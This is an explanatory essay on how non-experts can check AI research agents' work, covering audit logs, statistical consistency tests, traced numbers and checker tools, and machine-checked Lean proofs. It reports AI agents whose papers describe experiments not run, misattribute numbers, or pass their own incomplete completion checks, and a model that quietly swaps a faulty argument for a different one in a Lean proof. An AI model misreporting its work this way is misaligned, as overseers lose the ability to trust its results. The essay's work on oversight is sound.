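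People then reviewed 20 of the judgements and changed six, all to "supported". In five of the six, they had recovered files from the run that showed the claim was sound. As with DiscoveryAgent, the researchers were assessing their own system, and the assessment covered only three research problems. But XCIENTIST's advantage came mostly from keeping records that an auditor could find, a practice other developers could copy.

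### What a usable record contains

An outsider needs more than a plain log of instructions, actions and times. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues that a scientist also needs to know which file each result is in, which earlier files it came from, what evidence supports each claim, and who or what accepted it. For a partly expert reviewer, the most useful of these is probably the link from a claim to the run that produced it, because following a link takes no technical skill. Such links are feasible even for very large projects. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a twelve-week experiment in which AI agents kept a ledger connecting 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. A link can still lead to the wrong run, so somebody has to check that the number and the claim match.

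The record also has to include failed and abandoned runs, or nobody can detect selection later. Shah's team has called for logs of what an AI system tried, what failed and what it reported, according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*. A short explanation of the main choices would also help. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, proposes that researchers record during the work which choices AI shaped, so that others can check them.

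Versions matter because a file can change after someone cites it. The research assistant in *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) records which files each step read and wrote, with a digital fingerprint of their contents. If a chart changes after a notebook entry cites it, the software flags the citation as out of date. A manager who sees that flag beside a sales chart knows to ask for an update, even without understanding how the chart was made.

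Warnings need a fixed place next to the claims they qualify, because the coding agent's warning about reused data could not be traced once it was gone from the report. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a ledger that matches each of a paper's claims with its evidence and reviews, and lists the claims that the evidence does not support. Without understanding the analysis, an outsider can run a single command that redraws the paper's figures from the stored records and checks that they are identical to the published ones. The command doesn't verify the records themselves. Outsiders can regenerate those only from a separate archive of raw data, or by repeating the studies with AI models that may answer differently the second time.

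### Too much to read

A complete log may be so long that nobody reads it. *Human Oversight of Agentic Systems in Practice*, a 2026 interview study, supports this concern.

The software developers in that study seldom watched their AI agents' logs or reasoning traces, and mostly skimmed them when they did. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people also miss small errors in long step-by-step displays.

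*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) defines a research system as auditable only if checking a claim takes far less effort than producing it. A folder of raw logs fails this standard. In the paper's example, independent evaluators of an earlier version of The AI Scientist spent hours tracing code and logs to work out what the system had really optimised in one project. The definition also rules out any check that requires rerunning an experiment. That seems too strict, because rerunning a short program can be quicker than reading about it.

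Keeping detailed logs can also expose private information to people who don't need it, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out. The manager's folder, for example, holds customers' names and orders, which an outside statistician may have no right to see. The paper adds that detailed logs can still lack information that matters in a dispute. A log may show that an agent sent someone a message but not who authorised it to contact that person.

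These are good reasons not to expect a reviewer to read the whole log, but weaker reasons to discard it. A reviewer can't tell in advance which line will matter, and a short summary is hard to check without the full record. One compromise is the tool described in *Transect* (2026), which turns long records of AI agents' work into reports with links back to the source, so a reviewer can check a finding before relying on it. The paper warns that AI tools for scanning such records can sound too confident and that people may read too much into their findings.

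The deletion of the 212 orders might be one line in a log of ten thousand. If the forecast linked to a list of the deleted orders with the customers' names, the manager could find the hotel chain in a few minutes and leave the rest of the log to someone else.

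## How can an outsider test the numbers and the data?

A reviewer can find some errors from the numbers alone, without a log or knowledge of the subject. Suppose the AI system has also analysed a customer survey in which 25 people rated a new chair from 1 to 5, and the report gives an average rating of 3.47. The ratings are whole numbers, so their total must be too. A total of 86 gives an average of 86 ÷ 25 = 3.44, and the next possible total, 87, gives 87 ÷ 25 = 3.48. No total gives 3.47, so the report contains a mistake.

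### Impossible averages and mismatched statistics

The GRIM test, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", checks whether a reported average is possible given the number of whole-number answers behind it. The possible averages of n such answers are 1/n apart. With 25 answers they are 0.04 apart, so an average can end in only 25 of the 100 pairs of decimals from .00 to .99, and a figure mistyped at random would fail the test about 75% of the time. With 100 answers or more, every two-decimal average is possible, so the test can't detect errors. This is also true when 25 people each answer four questions and the report averages all 100 answers.

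*The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) applied the check to 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals. Only 71 contained averages suitable for testing. Of those, 36 had at least one average that appeared impossible, and 16 had several.

An impossible average may have an innocent cause. If six of the 25 customers skipped the question, the other 19 could have given ratings totalling 66, which average 3.47, and the report's only error would be the number of respondents. The manager can find the problem with a calculator but needs to see the ratings to explain it.

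Another check compares statistics that should agree. Many studies report a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, used statcheck, a free program that finds p-values in a paper and recalculates them from the statistics printed beside them. They ran it on more than 250,000 p-values from eight psychology journals. Half of the papers with such results had at least one p-value that didn't match the recalculated one, and one in eight had a mismatch large enough that it may have changed the conclusion about significance.

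Statcheck reads only results in one strict format and usually skips tables. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, found that it misses a result written with a semicolon in place of the required comma. Böschen has written a competing tool, but anyone can repeat the test. Because statcheck leaves out results it can't read, a user may think those results passed when they were never checked.

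Statcheck's warnings need checking too. Schmidt later added a postscript to *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016) about 1,120 test results, of which roughly 56 were inconsistent. Statcheck caught 29 of the inconsistent results (52%) and wrongly flagged 19 of the sound ones (under 2%). Because so few results were inconsistent, those 19 false alarms still made up 40% of all flags.

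GRIM and statcheck are good at catching slips people make when they copy or round numbers. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) points out that neither tool was designed with papers written entirely by an AI model, including the tables, in mind. If a program invents 25 ratings and averages them correctly, the average will always pass GRIM. Detecting invented data like this usually requires the individual ratings.

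### What the individual records add

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, began checking the trials submitted to it because he was worried about false data. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) covers 526 randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials (44%) for which he had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient, but in only six of the other 373 (2%).

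"False" here covers copied blocks of data, impossible values and wrong calculations, whether or not the researchers knew about them. Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if he thought the false data ruined it. He called 40 of the trials with spreadsheets (26%) zombies, and three of those without (1%).

Most of Carlisle's methods require no medical training. He coloured the cells of each spreadsheet by value so that repeats stood out, plotted columns in their original order to look for recurring sequences, counted how often each final digit appeared, and recalculated the averages in the paper. One spreadsheet had 536 rows and 91 columns, and its copied segments became obvious once he sorted the patients by age, height and weight. He had edited that paper through five revisions without seeing the spreadsheet, and the journal had published it. In another trial, he did not notice some repeated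 sequences until the fourth revision. The researchers then explained that a medical student had made the data up.

Some papers without spreadsheets also contained signs of false data. One reported 32 percentages, each based on an even number of patients. If odd and even numbers were equally likely and the counts were independent, the chance of that would be about 1 in 4 billion. But summary figures usually contained few clues. Carlisle also tested whether the differences between treatment groups in patients' average age, weight and so on were about as large as chance would produce. Of the 73 trials with false data, 61 passed at the threshold he used.

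The gap between 44% and 2% exaggerates what the spreadsheets contributed, because at first Carlisle asked for them only when a trial looked suspicious. In spring 2019 the journal began routinely asking for them for trials from the seven countries that submitted the most papers. The share of all submitted trials in which he found false data then rose from 4% (12 of 314) to 29% (61 of 212). This comparison is fairer because it includes every trial from each period, and false data are unlikely to have become seven times as common so suddenly. The true share could be higher or lower than 44%, because the verdicts were one man's opinion, he knew which country each trial came from, and he sometimes found false data only on a second or third look.

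The manager has an advantage over Carlisle, because the firm has its own copy of the original data. If the accounts list 18,400 orders and the file behind the forecast has 18,188, 212 orders are missing. Comparing the two month by month would show that many of the missing chairs were ordered in May. The manager could find the deletion this way without opening the log. But the firm has no second copy of numbers that come from the AI system's own experiments, such as test scores.

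### AI papers that don't match the work behind them

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested how well AI agents' papers match their experiments. This is the study behind the news report of integrity problems in 114 AI papers. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to earlier papers and set the conditions that a good follow-up must meet. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15, with the original paper, its code and data, and no time limit. An AI judge then applied three pass-or-fail checks to the 135 resulting papers. The first was integrity, which mostly meant that the paper matched the work the agent had done. The others were whether all the required files were there and whether the paper met the scientist's conditions.

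Only 21 papers passed the integrity gate. One had everything it was supposed to include, and none met the scientist's standard. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed the integrity gate, as did six from GPT-5.6 Sol and four from Claude Opus 5.5. No paper from the other six agents passed.

A single failed item was enough to fail a gate, which partly explains the low numbers. When Lee and colleagues allowed papers to fail up to a tenth of the items, 13 of Astra's papers passed, along with nine each from Sol and Opus 5.5. The other six agents still had none, so strict marking alone doesn't explain the gap between the two groups.

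The most common problem, in 90 papers, was a mismatch between the paper and its code. In 85 papers the reported numbers conflicted with the records, and 68 papers reported work that the agent had not done. Only two presented numbers typed into the program as though the program had computed them.

An outsider can find some of these problems with little more than counting. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, and took the list of experiments from the launch program. The check therefore reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started. Someone could have found the gap by comparing the plan with the list of runs, without understanding any of the methods.

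The number of passes also depends on the judge. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers for integrity. It passed 12, whereas the original judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed six. Both judges rated the OpenAI agents' papers cleanest, which is some reassurance that the original judge, an OpenAI model, wasn't favoring them. But nobody has established which judge is closer to a human expert's judgment.

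### Real numbers in the wrong place

A failed integrity check doesn't show whether an agent invented a number or took a real one from the wrong experiment. To find out, Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. They set aside 45 that were not results, such as program settings, and traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right result. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) appeared in the agent's files only as something else, and six had no source there. Correcting for how they had chosen the sample lowered the 89% to 81%.

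In one paper, the score of 0.9992 given for the agent's new method belonged to the older method it was supposed to beat. Another paper presented the result of a single run as the average of three. Elsewhere, a figure that should have been an average error was the standard deviation (a measure of how much results vary) from a different experiment.

The manager could meet the same problem in the forecast. Suppose the program tried its three models on last spring's sales and saved these errors:

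| Model | Garden chairs | Garden tables |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8.4% | 12.9% |
| B | 13.6% | 10.3% |
| C | 11.2% | 14.1% |

The program chose model C, and the report gives its error on chairs as 8.4%. If the manager searches the folder for "8.4", they will find it listed as model A's error. Model C's is 11.2%. The manager can notice this by reading the row and column labels, without understanding any of the models.

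Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that the obvious automatic check, searching the agents' files for a reported value, hardly works. The search accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in the other. To test how often a number turns up by accident, they also searched for values they had made wrong by changing the last digits. The search found 88% of these, because the files contain so many numbers.

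That last result also casts some doubt on the four-in-five figure. If most wrong values appear somewhere in the files by chance, most invented numbers would too, and the researchers could have counted them as misattributed. For example, one supposed multiplier of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds, which looks like a coincidence. But a number that belongs to a rival method in the same experiment seems unlikely to match by chance, and the researchers report only a few matches with unrelated lines. Misattribution was probably common, though the exact split between misattributed and invented numbers is uncertain.

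*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) observes that even when software records each run, somebody still has to compare the record with the report. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that AI agents insert numbers into reports directly from the result files instead of retyping them.

### A checker that uses decoys

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that does the comparison automatically. For each number in a paper, it collects the words around it, or the row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table. It then looks for the same value in the agent's result files. It ignores the agent's notes and code, because a number written there is no evidence that an experiment produced it. Each matching value gets a score for how well the words around it fit the claim:

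score = shared words ÷ √(all the different words in both × words around the claim).

A good score could still be luck, so the program repeats the search with ten decoys, false values close to the reported one. For a reported value of 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The program certifies the number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's.

Of the 211 numbers the researchers labelled by hand, the program certified 85, and 78 of those (92%) came from the right result. It did about equally well on papers the researchers set aside until they had settled its rules, where 27 of 29 certified numbers were right. The decoys made little difference to these figures, but they helped the program reject invented numbers, cutting the share of known false values it certified from about 19% to 1.3%.

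The program would still accept the wrong figure in the manager's report. Suppose the important words around the claim are "model", "C", "chairs", "spring" and "error", and the labels for the 8.4% are the same except for "A" instead of "C". The two sets share four of six different words, so the score is 4 ÷ √(6 × 5), or about 0.73. None of the decoys, which run from 7.4% to 9.4%, appears in the file. The program certifies the 8.4% because it doesn't check whether a different value would fit the words better. Seven of the 85 numbers it certified in the study were also wrong, so it is worth taking a quick look at the labels when a certified number is important.

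The researchers also gave the task to an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, along with the claim and the three best matches from the files. The table compares the methods on 129 numbers that were not used to tune them.

| Check | Supported numbers accepted (of 94) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| The value appears anywhere | 94 | 33 |
| AI model | 91 | 11 |
| Checker with decoys | 51 | 6 |
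| Both the AI model and the checker | 51 | 1 |

Nearly all the good numbers passed the AI model's check, but so did almost a third of the bad ones. Accepting only the numbers that passed both methods was much safer, because the two seldom made the same mistake. A reviewer could do the same and spend the time saved on the other numbers.

### Why "not verified" doesn't mean "false"

The checker certifies only about 23% of the numbers in a typical paper from the benchmark, but an uncertified number is not necessarily an error. In the papers the researchers had kept aside, they traced 19 of the 31 uncertified numbers to the right result themselves. If a reviewer flagged every uncertified number as an error, the false-alarm rate would be about two thirds.

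The program misses sound numbers for ordinary reasons. When a sentence reports several results, many of its words fit only one of them, which lowers the score of each. In a large table of similar results, a decoy may match a neighbouring entry as well as the true value matches its own. A badly labelled file gives the program few words to match, although a person might recognise the right line at once.

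So someone needs to look for the source of an uncertified number in the manager's forecast. If they can't find it, the next step is to ask the AI system to produce the figure again from a saved result. A number with no source in the files can still be correct, because the agent may have worked it out while writing and never saved it. But the manager shouldn't base an order on it until someone has reproduced it.

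Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the checker on 99 of the benchmark's papers. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Astra's figure comes from four papers, because many of the others had too much data for the program to finish in time or for the researchers to store.

The benchmark's judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity about as highly as Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers, although 99% of them appeared somewhere in its files. The researchers suspect that the judge looked mainly at a few headline figures, which Opus 5.5 got right, while many of its other numbers were harder to trace. They examined 14 of the uncertified numbers and found that some were sound and others were in no file, but that sample is too small to settle the matter. Reviewers still have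 good reason to include some minor figures when choosing what to check.

### A traceable number from an unsound test

Tracing a number shows where it came from, but the experiment behind it may be badly designed. *From Fluent to Verifiable* similarly argues that the usual records of data and code document what a system ran but not why its conclusion is correct. For example, a correctly labelled score may be the luckiest of fifty attempts.

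Suppose the AI system corrects its report, which now gives model C's error on chairs as 11.2%. The figure matches the right row and column of the results file, and rerunning the program reproduces it. But the program deleted the hotel chain's order for 400 chairs before it ran the test. The firm sold 2,000 chairs last spring, and the program compared model C's forecast of 1,421 with the remaining 1,600. Measured against actual sales, the forecast was 29% too low.

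## What is left to judge when a machine has checked the result?

Rerunning the manager's program confirms that model C's error on chairs is 11.2%, but not that the program tested the model properly. One simple check can fully verify some other results. Anyone can confirm that 8,051 = 83 × 97 by multiplying, although finding the two factors by hand means trying one divisor after another. The factors are a certificate, a piece of information that makes a claim easy to check.

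### Hard to find, easy to check

Certificates work just as well for results that nobody could find by hand. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors of a 270-digit number from an old public challenge. Weis found them in September 2026 with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The factors end in 919 and 489. Since 919 × 489 = 449,391, their product has to end in 391, as the number RSA-896 does. This is only a partial check, because somebody inventing factors could choose last digits that fit, but a computer can do the whole multiplication in a fraction of a second.

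Finding such factors is expensive. Factoring RSA-260, a slightly smaller number, took about 4,900 days of graphics-chip time and cost an estimated $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Eric Lu of the company Cognition found the factors on 3 September 2026 and published a detailed account of the method six days later. A reviewer can check the factors without reading the account or trusting Lu. In Weatherson's terms, the evidence completely screens off the producer's judgement.

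A certificate covers only the claim it was made for. The factors of RSA-896 are not evidence that the same method could break the much longer keys in everyday use. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) explains why ordinary computers still can't break those keys. Suppose an AI system gives the manager a plan for delivering all of next week's furniture in 12 vans. The manager can check that every order is in a van and that no van is overloaded. If the system also claims that 11 vans would not be enough, the plan does not help the manager check that claim, and there may be no quick way to check it.

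### What a proof assistant checks

Few claims have a certificate as simple as a multiplication, but a proof can be a certificate if it is detailed enough for a machine to check. Software that checks such proofs is called a proof assistant. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier results or from the axioms, the basic assumptions of mathematics.

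The author of a machine-checked proof can be an unreliable AI system. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) point out in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that an error in the search for a proof can make the check fail but can't make a false statement pass. Once the kernel accepts a complete proof, the formal theorem is true, and a reviewer who only wants to know that doesn't have to read the proof.

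Checking a theorem's statement instead of its proof saves a great deal of reading. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, but the theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. Someone who remembers school algebra and has a little help with the notation could compare that sentence with the formal version. Other theorems rest on long chains of definitions, which the reviewer also has to check.

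Eigner and colleagues describe what is left to judge with three terms. The claim is what the author states in words or formulas. The artefact is what the computer runs, such as a formal theorem, a statistical script or a simulation. The verdict is what the tool reports, such as "proof accepted" or "p < 0.05". If the tool is good, the verdict is right about the artefact. But the tool cannot check whether the artefact matches the claim, because it has no access to what the author meant.

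Their example is the claim that the largest value of x·e⁻ˣ, for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.36788, so the claim is false if 0.37 is meant to be exact and true if it is rounded. Their software tested both readings, and Lean refuted the exact one and proved the rounded one. Both verdicts are correct, but only the author can say which answers the question.

### A true theorem beside an unchecked argument

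The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time was a famous open problem. In 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can, as a written paper and a Lean version. The Lean version proves the theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the two versions and found that in places they contain different arguments. They claim that Lean's acceptance does not show the written paper to be right, but they do not claim that the paper is wrong.

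One mismatch between the paper and its Lean version concerns how smooth a function has to be. Mathematicians measure smoothness with derivatives. The first derivative is a function's rate of change, the second is the rate of change of the first, and so on. The paper turns a function F into a new function, and states that controlling a given number of the new function's derivatives takes four more derivatives of F. The Lean version requires five more. The paper's statement may be true, but the machine has checked only the weaker statement with five.

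The extra derivative comes from a small difference in method. Both arguments sum infinitely many terms, which shrink as the inverse cube of a frequency in the paper and as the inverse fourth power in the Lean proof. In two dimensions the inverse cube is enough to keep the sum finite, so the paper's claim looks correct. The final theorem doesn't depend on that claim, because the Lean proof uses the weaker version.

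In a more substantial mismatch, the paper bounds the effect of pressure with one formula, and the Lean proof derives a different one. The paper relies on a theorem from the earlier literature, whereas the Lean proof uses a simpler fact. When Bastounis and colleagues directed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to the two passages, the model identified the discrepancy in under four minutes. They still had to check both versions by hand, which they describe as delicate and very slow.

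They also give a school-level example in which the written argument is plainly wrong. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of this, which claimed that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a valid Lean proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Any reader could find the error by trying x = 0, where the expression equals 1 and the supposed factors give −1, but has little reason to try after hearing that Lean has accepted the proof.

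Substitutions like this are likely whenever Lean's acceptance is the only test. The AI system revises its attempt until Lean accepts it, and an attempt that repairs or replaces the argument passes as easily as one that follows it.

How much a difference between the written argument and the Lean proof matters depends on what the reader wants. Eigner and colleagues call an artefact statement-faithful if it establishes the author's claim with the same conditions and conclusion, and argument-faithful if it also follows the author's argument. Statement-faithfulness is enough for a reader who wants to know whether fluids can behave as the paper claims. A mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper also needs argument-faithfulness, because that step may be one that Lean never checked. Bastounis and colleagues want the paper to go through ordinary peer review, which seems right. Their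 suggestion that Lean may offer no confidence in the written argument is too strong as a general rule, since Lean has checked the parts of the paper that match the formal proof.

### A proof of the wrong theorem

A changed statement is more serious than a changed argument, because the machine has then checked a different claim. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of a translator that misreads "there are infinitely many odd numbers" as "there are infinitely many prime numbers". Both are true and provable, so Lean would accept a proof of the wrong one.

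Meta's attempt to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean shows that Lean can accept translations with serious errors. The project produced about 45,000 formal statements and definitions that Lean accepted, and relied mainly on other AI systems to check that they matched the books. According to its paper, the project had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book. Jack McCarthy looked through them and could not find one without a fatal error. Another reader found that the algebraic geometry the project had proved was exactly what Lean's standard library already contained.

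Some errors of this kind are hard to see because the original text makes an unstated assumption. Suppose a book defines n as the smallest non-negative whole number for which x + y = n has no solution in non-negative whole numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's usual command for finding the smallest member of a set of non-negative whole numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so a careless translation sets n to 0 without an error. A spreadsheet would mislead people in the same way if it reported 0 days until the first complaint when nobody had complained.

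Bastounis and colleagues use definitions like this to prove that no program can always translate faithfully. They consider an infinite family of equations with nine or more unknowns and show that no program can determine, for every equation in the family, whether the number n exists. Even a program that could solve the halting problem could not do this. The halting problem is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it in general.

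The theorem has little bearing on an ordinary review. It rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every possible document, but it does not show that any particular document cannot be checked. It also does not rule out a translator that sometimes answers "I don't know". A reviewer who is worried about a definition can ask the producer to prove that the defined thing exists, and treat the claim as unsettled if the producer provides no proof.

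Eigner and colleagues argue for keeping a person involved because the theorem shows that no algorithm can settle every question of faithfulness. But people have no known way to settle the whole infinite family either. The example of 0.37 supports their conclusion better, because more computing will not reveal what the author had in mind.

The amount of AI-written mathematics makes the task urgent. In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 manuscripts in 372 families of related work. Eigner and colleagues report that about 42% of the top-line results had Lean versions, and that OpenAI warned in its repository that some of the others could have issues. If each manuscript has one top-line result, roughly 300 have a Lean version and more than 400 do not. A reviewer who only wants to know whether one of the 300 results is true can compare the Lean statement with the manuscript's. For the rest, somebody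 has to follow the whole argument.

### How to check the statement

A reviewer who can't read Lean can ask for the formal statement in plain words and compare that with the original claim. Eigner and colleagues recommend a literal version, such as "the code checks the identity for a = 2, b = 3 only". Whoever writes it should not see the original claim or any comments in the code, because they could easily describe what the statement is supposed to mean instead of what it says. Comparing the two versions takes knowledge of the subject but hardly any knowledge of Lean. The check can still fail if the plain-words version contains translation errors.

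An accurate plain-words version of a theorem can also leave a problem unnoticed. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a project that uses AI agents to translate a standard reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. One theorem had contradictory conditions, even though an AI judge had found its plain-words version faithful to the source. Such a theorem is true only because it applies to nothing, in the same way that every customer who is both under 20 and over 60 has bought a hammock. Mei and Douglas now check for this by replacing a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one. If the proof still works, the conditions are probably contradictory.

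Their full method combines that test with two kinds of AI review and, where possible, a numerical check, which puts sample numbers into a formula to see whether both sides agree. They compared the full method with a single AI judge on three sets of statements that people had labelled correct or incorrect.

| Statements | Catch rate, combined checks | Catch rate, GPT-5.5 alone | False alarms, combined checks | False alarms, GPT-5.5 alone |
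|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical functions | 98% | 90% | 45% | 18% |
| Graduate problems | 97% | 91% | 38% | 11% |
| Undergraduate problems | 93% | 87% | 15% | 8% |

On the mathematical functions, five of the 105 statements that the combined checks accepted were wrong (4.8%), compared with 28 of the 178 that GPT-5.5 accepted (15.7%). These shares are high partly because 61% of all the statements in that set were incorrect. If 20% were incorrect, with the same catch and false-alarm rates, about 0.8% of the statements the combined checks accepted would be wrong, compared with 2.9% of those GPT-5.5 accepted.

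Because Mei and Douglas chose to be strict, people have to look again at nearly half of the correct statements about functions. Strictness makes sense for a library on which others will build, since one wrong statement can spoil many later results. They were testing their own method, and they had modelled some of the errors in the first set on their system's past mistakes, so the method may do less well on unfamiliar errors.

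Listing a proof's assumptions takes much less work, because one command in Lean lists every axiom behind the proof. Authors can also mark a missing step with the word "sorry", and the file will still run, with a warning. Eigner and colleagues count a result as proved only if its proof contains no "sorry" and relies on nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A reviewer who sees any other axiom in the list can ask what it is without understanding a line of the proof. The answer matters because an extra axiom might assume what the author set out to prove.

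The reviewer can also have someone change one condition and run the check again. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 equals −9 when x is −2, so no sound proof can work without the condition that x is at least −1. If Lean still accepts the proof after that condition is removed, the formal statement must be about something else. But sometimes a condition is unnecessary. Another of Eigner and colleagues' examples is that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. This is also true for negative whole numbers, so extending it to them does no harm. The reviewer therefore needs to know enough about the subject to say beforehand which conditions should matter.

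### Passing tests and agreeing scripts

Software tests leave the same gap between claim and artefact. A program passes if it gives the expected output for the inputs that somebody thought to try. Eigner and colleagues cite a study in which a substantial share of the programs that had passed a standard set of tests failed once researchers made the tests more thorough. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the program that ignored refunds had also passed its tests. Someone can look for such a gap by deliberately breaking a program, for instance by making it add refunds to the bill, and seeing whether any test fails. If none does, passing the tests is no evidence that the program handles refunds correctly.

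Eigner and colleagues built software that checks a statistical analysis by running it as separate scripts in Python and R, two programming languages with separately written statistical tools, and comparing the results. If the numbers agree, the arithmetic is very probably right for those data and that method. But both scripts follow the same plan, so their agreement is no evidence that the plan suits the claim. Even a simple claim such as "group B scores higher than group A" can lead to several different tests, depending on whether the test compares averages or rankings and whether it looks for a difference in one direction or both. When the plan leaves such a choice open, the software runs the alternatives separately and reports each result.

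The manager can use the same checks on the forecast. Somebody who reads code might describe the script as comparing the forecast with last spring's chair sales "after removing 212 orders", and those last four words are enough to show the manager that it tested a different claim from the one in the report. If nobody can read the code, the manager can copy the order file, change the hotel chain's order from 400 chairs to 500, and have the script rerun on the copy. If the error is still exactly 11.2%, the script is probably ignoring that order.

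## Can several partial experts, or an AI assistant, supply what one reviewer lacks?

The manager's colleagues know things the manager doesn't. The warehouse supervisor knows when chairs ran out, and the web developer knows when the online shop was down. Neither alone could say why sales fell in a particular week, but each could often rule out their own area as the cause. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from this kind of limited knowledge.

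### Specialists who can only rule things out

Suppose a firm's AI system has explained several hundred past drops in sales, attributing each to one of four causes: a price rise, a stock shortage, a website fault or a rival's promotion. The firm's manager has four colleagues, each able to judge a different cause. For every drop, the manager picks one of them at random and asks whether the cause was the one they know about. Yin and colleagues call a "yes" an ordinary label, because it identifies the cause, and a "no" a complementary label, because it only rules one out.

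Let K be the number of options and A the AI system's accuracy. When the system is right, its answer can't be the option that the colleague ruled out. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and because the manager picked the colleague at random, each of these is equally likely to be the one ruled out. So the system chooses a ruled-out option with probability (1 − A) ÷ (K − 1). If q is the share of ruled-out options that the system avoided, then

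1 − q = (1 − A) ÷ (K − 1), and so A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

If there are four options and the system avoided the ruled-out one 90% of the time, its accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%. The 90% overstates its accuracy because two-thirds of wrong answers also avoid the ruled-out option. A system that guessed at random would avoid the ruled-out option 75% of the time, and the formula correctly gives it an accuracy of 25%.

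A "no" carries less information than a right answer, because the formula multiplies any sampling error in q by three. The variance, which measures how much an estimate varies from sample to sample, is (K − 1)²q(1 − q) ÷ n for n complementary labels and A(1 − A) ÷ n for n ordinary ones. Here these are 0.81 ÷ n and 0.21 ÷ n, so it takes about 3.9 complementary labels to match the precision of one ordinary label. In general, it takes 1 + (K − 2) ÷ A.

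The number of complementary labels (each ruling out one option) needed to match the precision of one ordinary label rises quickly when there are many options and the system's accuracy is low. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it is 71. Yin and colleagues tested an AI model that had to sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries and was right about 20% of the time. On the smaller of two sets of reports, the estimate of its accuracy from complementary labels had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. The method did much better on medical abstracts, where it estimated accuracy at 68.8%, compared with 70.4% from ordinary labels.

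In these experiments, the researchers generated every "no" from an answer key instead of asking specialists, so the results confirm the algebra but don't show how reliably real specialists rule out answers. If each of the four colleagues wrongly rejected their own cause in one of every ten cases where it was the right answer, a system with an accuracy of 70% would appear to have about 64%.

It also matters that the colleague is chosen at random. If people instead volunteered the causes they found most absurd, the system would probably have avoided those causes too, and its estimated accuracy would be far too high.

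Logs and reports seldom meet these conditions. The forecast is a set of numbers rather than a choice from a short list. Nobody can list every mistake a program might have made and find a specialist for each. Yin and colleagues suggest turning some open questions into lists, for example by asking the engineers behind each part of a product whether a bug came from their part. That works if the list of parts is complete and the bug has a single source.

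The method also estimates accuracy over many answers, but the manager usually wants to know whether one particular answer is right. A partial expert can still help with that by ruling out an option. If the system's explanation is a stock shortage, but the warehouse supervisor had 600 chairs that week, the explanation is wrong, although nobody knows the right one. If the supervisor rules out an option other than the system's answer, the chance that the answer is right rises only from 70% to 78% (0.7 ÷ 0.9).

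### Asking the AI system for help

If no colleague at the firm knows enough statistics to judge the margin of error, the manager may turn to an AI system for help. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could use such help to tell when an AI's answers were wrong. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. In fact, it had been right on three of each person's four questions.

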